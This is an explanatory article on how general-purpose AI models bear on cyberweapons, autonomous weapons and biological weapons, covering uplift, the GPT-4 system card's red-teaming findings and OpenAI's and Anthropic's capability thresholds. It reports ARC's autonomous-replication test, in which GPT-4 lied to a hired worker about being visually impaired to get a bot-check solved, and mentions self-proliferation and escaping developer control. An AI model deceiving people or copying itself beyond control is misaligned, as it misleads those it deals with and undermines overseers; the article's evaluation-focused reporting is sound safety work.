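# Weapons-relevant capabilities of general-purpose AI: cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and biological weapons

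## What makes a model's capability relevant to weapons

General-purpose AI models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of data to do many different tasks, including writing text, programming, answering scientific questions, describing images and operating other software. Older AI systems mostly did one thing, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Most of what people do with general-purpose models has nothing to do with weapons, but the models also have some weapons-relevant capabilities. These are things a model can do that materially help a person make, obtain or use a weapon, or that work as weapons themselves. Discussion of these capabilities mostly concerns cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and biological weapons.

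The term "general-purpose" has no precise boundary. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, according to the European Commission. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, also counts models trained on biological data if researchers can adapt them to many uses. Most of the debate about weapons concerns the models behind chatbots and agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human oversight). But the distinction between these models and specialised scientific software is becoming less clear, because agents can now run such software for a user who only types requests in plain language.

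Developers could unintentionally build models skilled in cyber offence or weapons design, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out. This is because the same knowledge or skill can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, which is known as dual use. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in real software. The software's owner can use that list to repair the flaws, but an intruder can use it to break in before they are repaired. Biological knowledge is also dual-use. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research institute, therefore argues against blanket prohibitions and for managed access, which would open the most powerful tools to people who can show a legitimate use.

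### The three kinds of weapon

A cyberweapon is software, or a way of using software, that breaks into, disrupts or destroys computer systems. Its core is often an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to make a system do what its owner did not allow. Attackers prize zero-days above other flaws, because the people who could fix a zero-day do not yet know that it exists. The damage starts inside computers and spreads to whatever depends on them, such as hospitals or payments. WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms of 2017, are familiar examples. (A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine.)

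A biological weapon is a pathogen, such as a virus or a bacterium, or a toxin that someone releases on purpose to cause disease, death or incapacity in people, animals or plants. AI companies and governments usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. Chemical weapons harm through toxic substances, nuclear weapons through a nuclear explosion, and radiological weapons by scattering radioactive material without such an explosion. Biological weapons get the most attention of the four in discussions of AI, for two reasons. A pathogen can multiply and pass from person to person, so a small release can cause a large outbreak. Lack of expertise is also plausibly a bigger part of the obstacle than it is for nuclear weapons, which require material so scarce that good advice alone is of little use.

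The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) and many states define an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and engages targets without further human action. Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser, explains in the organisation's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that sensors and software compare the weapon's surroundings with a generalised description of a target, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. Such weapons do not require AI, and some air-defence systems already have autonomous modes that run on simple fixed rules.

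These definitions use different criteria. A biological weapon is defined by the agent that does the harm, a cyberweapon by where the attack happens, and an autonomous weapon, which may carry ordinary explosives, by the fact that no person chooses the target.

### Adviser, operator, component

A model can be an adviser, answering questions while a person does the work. It can be an operator, carrying out the steps itself, for instance by running commands on a network. It can also be a component of a weapon system or of the process an armed force uses to pick targets.

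In biology, models matter mainly as advisers. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway, because an attacker would still need materials, successful laboratory work and a means of release, and could fail at any of them. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model can give faster answers than a search engine, tailor them to the user's situation, help when a procedure goes wrong, and supply some of the practical know-how that people normally learn only in the laboratory. Models may come to do more than advise, since agents can already operate some laboratory equipment and biological design tools, although Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much this helps people without training.

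Cyberattacks are well suited to a model acting as the operator, because most of the work, from searching for a flaw to stealing data, can be done in software. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues already described cyber offence as including sensible decisions after a break-in and evading the defenders, as well as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Models also assist human attackers. In the evidence that Bengio and colleagues gathered, which stops in December 2025 and may now be out of date, AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger.

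In an autonomous weapon, the model is one component. It might identify objects in a camera image or help to steer, and the danger comes from the whole system. Decision-support software is related, but it only informs a human decision, such as the choice of a target, without carrying it out. A system that only proposes targets falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because a person still has to act. The definition does not cover how much of a safeguard that person's approval is if it comes after a few seconds and at the end of a long list.

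A model's role determines who can prevent the harm. If the model advises people, the company can train it to refuse certain questions. If the model carries out operations itself, the company can also train it to refuse, but has to control which networks it can reach as well. If the model is a component of a weapon, the buyer is usually open and official, often a government, so contracts, military rules and law limit its use.

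A company has less control over how people use an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. Guerra's team tested several such models and found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of the leading models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove.

### How risk classifications group them

Published classifications of AI risk often put all three kinds under one heading. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at MIT, collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One subdomain, in the domain on malicious actors and misuse, has the title "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". It takes in the development of cyberweapons, the development or improvement of other weapons (the examples are lethal autonomous weapons,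 CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives), and the use of weapons to cause mass harm. It has the number 4.2 in the paper and 4.3 in the online version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

Shevlane and colleagues started from the model. They asked which abilities could lead to extreme harm, by which they meant something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the political order. (Companies and legislators have since set numerical limits of their own.) Their list has nine entries:

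- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell a test from real use
- self-proliferation, which includes escaping its developer's control and running copies of itself elsewhere

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" includes weapons acquisition in a list of dangerous capabilities that is not meant to be complete. Weapons acquisition covers gaining access to existing weapons and contributing to new ones, and the paper's main example is a biological weapon. According to the paper, the most dangerous situations are likely to involve several of these capabilities at once, and a user, other people or other AI systems can sometimes supply what a model lacks. Its rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if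 its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm were it misused or misaligned. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions.

There are decent reasons to group cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and biological weapons together. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that one model can assist with both cyberattacks and weapons development, so a safeguard in that model can reduce several risks together. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controls over weaponisation, uses nearly the same three groups (CBRN proliferation, offensive cyber operations and autonomous military functions) because these national-security worries are behind much of current AI policy.

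But grouping cyberattacks with other weapons under one heading can make an estimate hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, using the MIT categories. The experts who rated the weapons and cyberattacks category gave an average probability of 21% for catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments continued their existing practices, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 27.5%. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, the average was 12%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A pandemic could meet the first condition, and a computer worm could meet the second without killing anyone, but the 21% estimate does not separate the two. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have pictured different routes to the same threshold, and they rightly describe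 the figures as summaries of belief. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions of catastrophe produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date.

The headings also don't clearly separate harms by who acts. The MIT classification has a separate subdomain for "dangerous capabilities" of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues place harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, and harm that could also come from misalignment or accident under dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge that the two overlap and that help with a bioweapon plausibly fits both. The same network intrusion would be classified differently depending on whether a criminal ordered it or an AI agent began it unprompted.

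A list of dangerous capabilities fits autonomous weapons less well than it fits cyberweapons or biological weapons. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out the risk that a model does an important job badly, because they were concerned with misuse and misalignment. A model's incompetence protects people when it gives a would-be poisoner bad advice, but endangers them when it mistakes a bus for a military truck. Such a list will therefore miss much of what can go wrong when a model becomes part of a weapon.

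### Uplift

Slattery and colleagues state that their repository does not record how likely or how severe each risk is. Judging the size of a risk requires knowing the model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, today usually the internet. For example, a model that can recite a textbook gives little uplift to anyone who can borrow the textbook. An uplift study measures this difference directly by comparing people's performance with the model to their performance with the baseline tools alone.

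A made-up example shows why uplift at one task can differ so much from uplift for a whole project. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and all five must succeed. If success at one stage does not change the odds at another, the project's chance of success is the product of the five, or about 3%.

| Chance at each stage | Calculation | Chance that the project succeeds |
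|---|---|---|
| 50% at all five | 0.5⁵ | about 3% |
| 90% at one, 50% at the other four | 0.9 × 0.5⁴ | about 6% |
| 90% at all five | 0.9⁵ | about 59% |

Excellent help at a single stage nearly doubles the chance of success, but the project still fails about 94% of the time. The same help at every stage makes success about 19 times as likely. An impressive result on one laboratory task, or on one step of an intrusion, is therefore weak evidence of how much a model helps with the whole project unless its effect on the other stages is also known.

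If one of the five stages is a bottleneck with only a 1% chance of success, and the model can't help with it, raising the other four from 50% to 90% increases the overall chance from about 0.06% to about 0.66%. That is about ten times higher but still below 1%. Experts who stress the physical barriers to biological weapons are in effect arguing that such a stage exists. A cyberattack may have no such stage, because a model can work on most of the stages itself.

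Independence between stages is a strong assumption, because skilled teams tend to do well at every stage and unskilled teams badly. In the extreme case, where half of all teams would pass every stage and the other half would fail every stage, the overall chance of success starts at 50% rather than 3%. Raising the success rate at one stage to 90% then makes no difference, because the weak teams still fail the other four. The example also allows only one attempt, while a real attacker may try again.

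The choice of baseline can matter as much as the measurement. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates a model's cyber risk as "Limited" if the model causes no material shift in the balance between attack and defence and does not materially expand the threats relative to comparable open-weight models. This baseline is reasonable in that withholding a model prevents little if anyone can download its equal, but it rises as open-weight models improve. Suppose that successive generations of models raise the chance of success at every stage of the five-stage project from 50% to 60%, then 70%, 80% and 90%. The chance of completing the whole project goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. A developer that compares each generation only with the one before will see the chance roughly double each time, but will never report the nineteenfold rise. The same caution applies to what Bengio and colleagues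 call marginal risk, the amount by which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Direct measurements of uplift are scarce, so people often rely on tests of things that are easier to measure. A well-known benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests a model's hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The LLM Mirage* objects that it mainly tests knowledge and leaves out competence at procedures. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That test is closer to practice, but it still measures the model's answers rather than what a person could do with them.

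Cyber capability is easier to test realistically than biological capability. Beam's developer used 50 "capture-the-flag" challenges, security puzzles in which the model has to actually break into a practice target. In biology, laws, treaties and the danger of publishing the results limit realistic testing, so researchers use harmless tasks that resemble the real ones. Even a good cyber test doesn't show how the capability would lead to harm, and *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that few published risk models explain this.

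### System cards, red teaming and thresholds

Much of the public evidence about individual models comes from their developers, who report a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card. One of the methods they use is red teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour from a model. Success shows that the behaviour is possible, but failure is weaker evidence that it is not, since someone more skilled or more patient might have succeeded.

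A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such frameworks typically contain if-then commitments of this kind. Several developers added safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that their models could help novices make biological weapons.

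## The GPT-4 System Card of March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* is an early attempt by a developer to report the weapons risks of a model it was releasing to the public. OpenAI published the card alongside GPT-4 in March 2023 and reprinted it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card covers twelve kinds of risk, from made-up facts to job losses. One section covers nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and another covers cybersecurity.

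Earlier policy papers had discussed such dangers, but as future ones. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin (2023) that he could not recall a developer previously describing what it had tried with an actual system and what the system could do. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, Gaulkin's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also notes that OpenAI used NATO's definition of the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, and suggests that this might be a first for a Silicon Valley product launch.

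### How OpenAI tested the model

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month. More than 50 took part. Some worked in weapons-relevant fields such as chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, while others came from fields such as law, education, economics and healthcare. OpenAI first guessed which areas were most dangerous, then alternated between having the experts test them and adding safeguards.

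OpenAI acknowledged gaps in its group of testers. Most had advanced degrees or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought its way of recruiting them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

The system card describes two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with few safeguards, and used it to show what the model could do without restrictions. GPT-4-launch, the public version, had further training to make it helpful and harmless. For this, OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI also used a copy of GPT-4 to grade answers against a written rubric, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless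 ones.

OpenAI used the experts' work in this training. For example, it collected extra data to teach the model to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure covers all disallowed content, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for weapons.

Refusal training also leaves the underlying knowledge in place. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's basic capabilities "remain latent" and that users could still get around its refusals. The company had removed some erotic content and, where feasible, personal information from the training text, but the card does not mention removing information about weapons.

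### Nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons

For Section 2.6 of the card, "Proliferation of Conventional and Unconventional Weapons", testers examined whether GPT-4 could give people the information needed to develop, acquire or disperse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's main conclusion was that access to GPT-4 is not enough by itself, because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licences often make hard to get.

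But the model could change what information people had and how quickly they got it. The testers chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form non-experts can understand. It expected this to be most useful to individuals and groups without scientific training.

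GPT-4 could also give general background on earlier attempts to obtain such weapons, comment on a user's plans for acquiring one, and modify some known biochemical compounds, including harmful ones. The testers could not get it to design new compounds.

Many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use or proposed impractical solutions, and some contained factual errors that could have delayed or ruined a project. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong, and requests for multi-step instructions were more likely to produce vague or inaccurate answers. The model also repeated common misconceptions about radioactivity. Its mistakes often sounded persuasive, and the people OpenAI expected the model to help most are the least able to notice them. A novice who follows a confident wrong answer could end up worse off than one who used a search engine.

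The comparison with search engines is the closest thing in the card to a measurement of uplift, and it has the right baseline. But it is hard to interpret. The testers were experts who knew which questions to ask and could recognise a bad answer, so the hours they saved may be a poor guide to what a novice would save. OpenAI also did not publish how many people took part, how many questions they asked, how long the searches took or who judged the accuracy.

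Saving time also does not necessarily raise the chance of success, because someone who would have found the information a few hours later still faces the same laboratory work. The saving matters more for a person who would otherwise have given up, or who needs to answer hundreds of such questions. Burden doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to obtaining these weapons, but of the ways the model could help, the time saved worried him most. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a research institute, was glad that OpenAI had described information as only one of the things needed to obtain such a weapon. He told Gaulkin that GPT-4 did not really seem to supply the scientific steps that come after acquiring materials.

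### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the outside experts compared GPT-4 with the tools that attackers already use. They looked at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access, for instance with a fake email from a colleague.

GPT-4 could explain some security flaws in a program if the program fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It performed poorly at building exploits for the flaws. It was no better than existing tools at scouting a network or moving through it, and it was worse at complex work such as finding previously unknown flaws.

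In tests of social engineering, GPT-4 struggled with factual tasks, such as listing possible targets, and could not make good use of recent information. But it wrote realistic messages once a tester supplied background about a target. One expert used it to draft emails aimed at a company's employees. OpenAI judged that GPT-4's cyber capabilities were not vastly superior to those of earlier models, but that it continued a trend of making some steps of an attack cheaper.

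These findings are easier to interpret than the ones on CBRN weapons, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Still, OpenAI did not publish how many exploits the experts asked for or how many worked. OpenAI attributed the model's weakness partly to its limited context window and its tendency to make things up. Neither limit was permanent, and the final version of GPT-4 already had a longer context window than the versions some testers used. The leading models of 2026 are far better at this kind of work.

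### The test of autonomous replication

OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could autonomously replicate, meaning run copies of itself and gather the resources to keep them going without human help. OpenAI traced this idea to the Morris worm of 1988.

A language model only produces text, so ARC placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account giving access to a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included setting up another language model on a new server, making sensible plans, sending a deceptive email to a particular person, and hiring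 people online for small jobs. ARC describes this work in METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023).

In one well-known example, the model asked a hired worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to think aloud, the model reasoned that it should not reveal the truth, and it then replied that it was a person with impaired vision.

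Overall, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication, but this result was preliminary. ARC could not fine-tune the model for the task or test the final version, which had the longer context window and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a later paper by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues from the same team, describes the capability ARC tested as acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new challenges. This corresponds to self-proliferation in the list by Shevlane and colleagues. Despite the word "autonomous", ARC's test was not a test of autonomous weapons, as it involved no sensors, targets or use of force. A program that copies itself across servers might never injure anyone, and a weapon doesn't need that ability to select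 and attack targets. The capability overlaps more with cyberweapons, since a program that deceives people and hides its traces on a server is doing some of what an intruder does.

### Autonomous and conventional weapons

The card contains nothing about autonomous weapons. OpenAI did not discuss whether GPT-4 could pick out targets, help steer a drone or form part of a weapon, or whether armed forces might use it for decision support. The word "autonomous" appears only in connection with ARC's test.

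A few passages are indirectly relevant to autonomous weapons. OpenAI's rules banned using its models for high-risk government decisions, but the card's examples are law enforcement, criminal justice, migration and asylum rather than military decisions. OpenAI also studied GPT-4's effect on international stability and concluded that the main effect would probably be more demand for competing products in other countries. In the technical report, OpenAI credits one employee, Sarah Shoker, with red teaming on non-proliferation, national security and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns that law, but the card has no findings on it.

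OpenAI widened the gap by explicitly excluding two things from the card's scope: GPT-4's ability to interpret images, and custom fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further for a particular purpose. A weapon that recognises targets would often depend on images, and a military customer might well want to fine-tune the model. These omissions are understandable for a chatbot in early 2023, but they mean the card contains no evidence about GPT-4 as a component of a weapon.

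Conventional weapons get hardly more attention, although the title of section 2.6 mentions them. The section covers them only in a footnote, where OpenAI notes that models like GPT-4 can also contribute to conventional weapons such as small arms. Elsewhere, the card's examples of harmful content include a request about unlicensed firearms, which the launch version of GPT-4 refused.

### The testers' own accounts

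Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours testing GPT-4, mostly in a version without the safety training. She told Gaulkin that she was looking for anything that made the model much more dangerous than Google. She found its detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel", but said, "I didn't think it was that scary." She thought most of the risk came from malicious people who exist anyway and for whom GPT-4 was one more tool, but that this could change if the technology improved significantly or if someone connected it to other systems.

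Kahn's account also shows that the testing went beyond what OpenAI published. For example, she examined whether GPT-4 could help someone corrupt data to disrupt military security and weapons systems, but the card includes no results on this. According to Gaulkin, no one rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods, which suggests that readers should treat the "several hours" as an informal observation.

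Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, was more worried. He told the Financial Times that he had used GPT-4, with added sources such as scientific papers, to suggest a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon (*OpenAI's red team*, 2023). He saw a "significant risk" of people using the model for dangerous chemistry, according to Business Insider (*A professor hired by OpenAI to test GPT-4 says there's 'significant risk'*, 2023).

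This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding, in section 2.6, that testers could not get GPT-4 to design new biochemical substances. The card's section on interactions with other systems describes a tester who connected GPT-4 to search and chemistry software and had it find a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI warned that the same approach could work for dangerous compounds. The added tools may explain the difference, since both accounts can be true if the finding in section 2.6 concerns the model alone. Suggesting a compound is also much less than making it or showing that it works. Even so, someone who read only section 2.6 would underestimate what skilled users could do with GPT-4.

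Other testers wanted more testing. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined whether GPT-4 could help criminals. According to CSET, she pointed out that systems behave differently in real use and proposed a public record of incidents. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023), Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that red teaming needed to go further.

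### How much the evidence supports

As with any red teaming, the card is better evidence of what GPT-4 could do than of what it could not do, and it gives little idea of how often the model succeeded. OpenAI described its printed examples as "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns. Its automated tests measured how often the model produced unwanted content, but they covered categories such as hate speech, self-harm and advice on illegal activities. The findings on CBRN weapons and cybersecurity rest on expert judgement, without counts of successes and failures. They also lack a control group of similar people doing the same tasks without the model, which later trials with novices included.

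Some of this secrecy was reasonable. Shoker explained that the aim was to inform well-meaning readers "without informing bad actors", and a full record of the answers could have been dangerous. But publishing the number of testers per field, the number of questions and the share of usable answers would not have helped attackers, and it would have let outsiders judge whether "several hours" was typical or the best of many attempts. Burden liked the card but pointed out that internal testing can pressure an organisation to "shove things under the rug".

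OpenAI also did not estimate how likely misuse was, and stated that the testers' work was not meant to provide such an estimate. The expected harm depends on how many people try to build a weapon, how much the model raises their chance of success, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. The testing mainly addressed how much the model raises the chance of success, and on that question it mostly produced observations about time and the quality of answers.

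OpenAI also did not state what result would have stopped the release. At the end of the card, it recommended that developers demand assurance of sufficient safety above a "safety critical threshold", but it did not define such a threshold for weapons or anything else. By the time of the *GPT‑4o System Card*, OpenAI's cards included evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, which set thresholds in advance.

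## How OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds for weapons capabilities

OpenAI published its first thresholds for weapons-relevant capabilities in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, nine months after the GPT-4 system card. The framework listed levels of risk at which OpenAI would hold back a release or stop developing a model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had published the first version of its similar Responsible Scaling Policy three months earlier. Both documents were voluntary, and both companies have since rewritten them. The rewrites changed which weapons risks count, how capable a model has to be before stronger safeguards apply, and what each company promises to do at that point.

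### OpenAI's first version

The Beta had four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included the kind of self-replication that ARC had tested GPT-4 for. OpenAI planned to rate its models as low, medium, high or critical in each. It wanted to prevent catastrophes, which it defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals", without specifying how many.

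For CBRN threats, a model rated low if it was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and medium if it meaningfully helped existing experts create a known threat. OpenAI's explanation of medium mentions learning critical information faster than existing resources allow, so GPT-4 might have rated medium for saving its testers several hours. In cybersecurity, a model rated medium if it made attackers more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks.

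OpenAI would rate each model with and without its safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. For example, a model that could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course make a biological weapon would be rated high without safeguards. OpenAI could still release it if refusals, restricted access or other measures reduced the risk to medium.

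The Beta also included a template for reporting results, with invented ratings and blanks in place of numbers. One sample test compared biologists who had a search engine and a GPT model with biologists who had only the search engine. OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 had lacked this search-only control group. OpenAI described its thresholds as "speculative" and expected to refine them.

### Version 2: High and Critical

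In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no practical part in its work. It kept three "tracked" categories, which it measures for every release the framework covers: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

A High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model with a High capability. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is developing the model. The table compares the weapons thresholds in the two versions.

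| Threshold | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High (all CBRN in the Beta) | The model enables an expert to develop a new threat, or helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
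| Biology and chemistry, Critical (all CBRN in the Beta) | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or helps anyone at all to create a known one, or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new threat without human intervention | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
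| Cybersecurity, High | A model with tools finds and demonstrates high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out a whole operation unaided after receiving a detailed strategy | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations |
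| Cybersecurity, Critical | A model with tools develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels across all software projects unaided, or devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal | A model with tools develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal |

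A hardened target is one that its owner has strengthened against attack. "Counterfactual" assistance is help the person would not have had without the model. OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous new threat is one comparable to a new Class A biological agent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses Class A for agents that spread easily and kill many of the people they infect.

Version 2 is more lenient in some respects. In the Beta, a model was High if it helped an expert create even a weak new threat, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of catastrophic threats. Under version 2, such a model falls below both the High and Critical thresholds if it gives novices no useful help. A model that could help people without any training make a known weapon was Critical in the Beta but is only High under version 2.

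Other changes make the thresholds easier to reach. The Beta's critical level in cybersecurity required exploits across all software projects, a standard close to never failing, whereas version 2 requires them in "many" critical systems. The comparison with 2021 also makes the thresholds easier to reach. Its baseline stays fixed as newer models appear, unlike the one in Beam's technical report, so small improvements add up.

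### Severe harm and the five criteria

In version 2, OpenAI added the number of people harmed to its definition of severe harm, which is now the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Shevlane and colleagues had used a similar figure for economic damage but a higher one for deaths, in the tens of thousands.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

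- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible scenario in which the capability leads to severe harm.
- Net new: the same actors could not achieve the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can stop it once the outcome has occurred.

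OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from a tracked category to a "research category", which it studies but for which it sets no High or Critical threshold. It argued that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that the material and equipment are very hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. OpenAI does not say which of its criteria the risk fails, but it is presumably measurability. If a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or get closer to a nuclear one without being noticed, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. It also trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons.

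These reasons fit nuclear weapons better than radiological ones, which do not need a nuclear explosion. On radiological weapons, OpenAI wrote only that its nuclear work informs its work on them and that nuclear risks are probably much more severe. This is a reason to study nuclear risks first, but hardly a reason to have no radiological threshold.

### How OpenAI decides that a model has crossed a threshold

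OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that counts as a warning sign. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. If the tests leave doubt, OpenAI can order deeper studies, such as red teaming by experts or laboratory trials. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a committee of the board.

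A threshold is a written description, and no test score settles whether a model has reached it. OpenAI calls the final judgement "holistic". Judging this way lets experts discount a badly designed test, but it also lets a company that wants to release a model explain away an inconvenient result.

### OpenAI's framework since version 2

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Its two upper tiers for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. But it covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

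Version 2 did not yet specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, and OpenAI committed to halting further development of any such model until it had specified them. OpenAI had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

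Eleven days later, OpenAI had still not updated the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company needed a broader approach than the current framework and would revise it. If Astra did have Critical capabilities, the revision was already late. In the meantime, OpenAI relied on new safeguards and pauses. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and let work on Astra continue only where it met the strictest security requirements. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

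In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. OpenAI kept the High and Critical levels. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

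### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic built its policy on if-then commitments and grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away.

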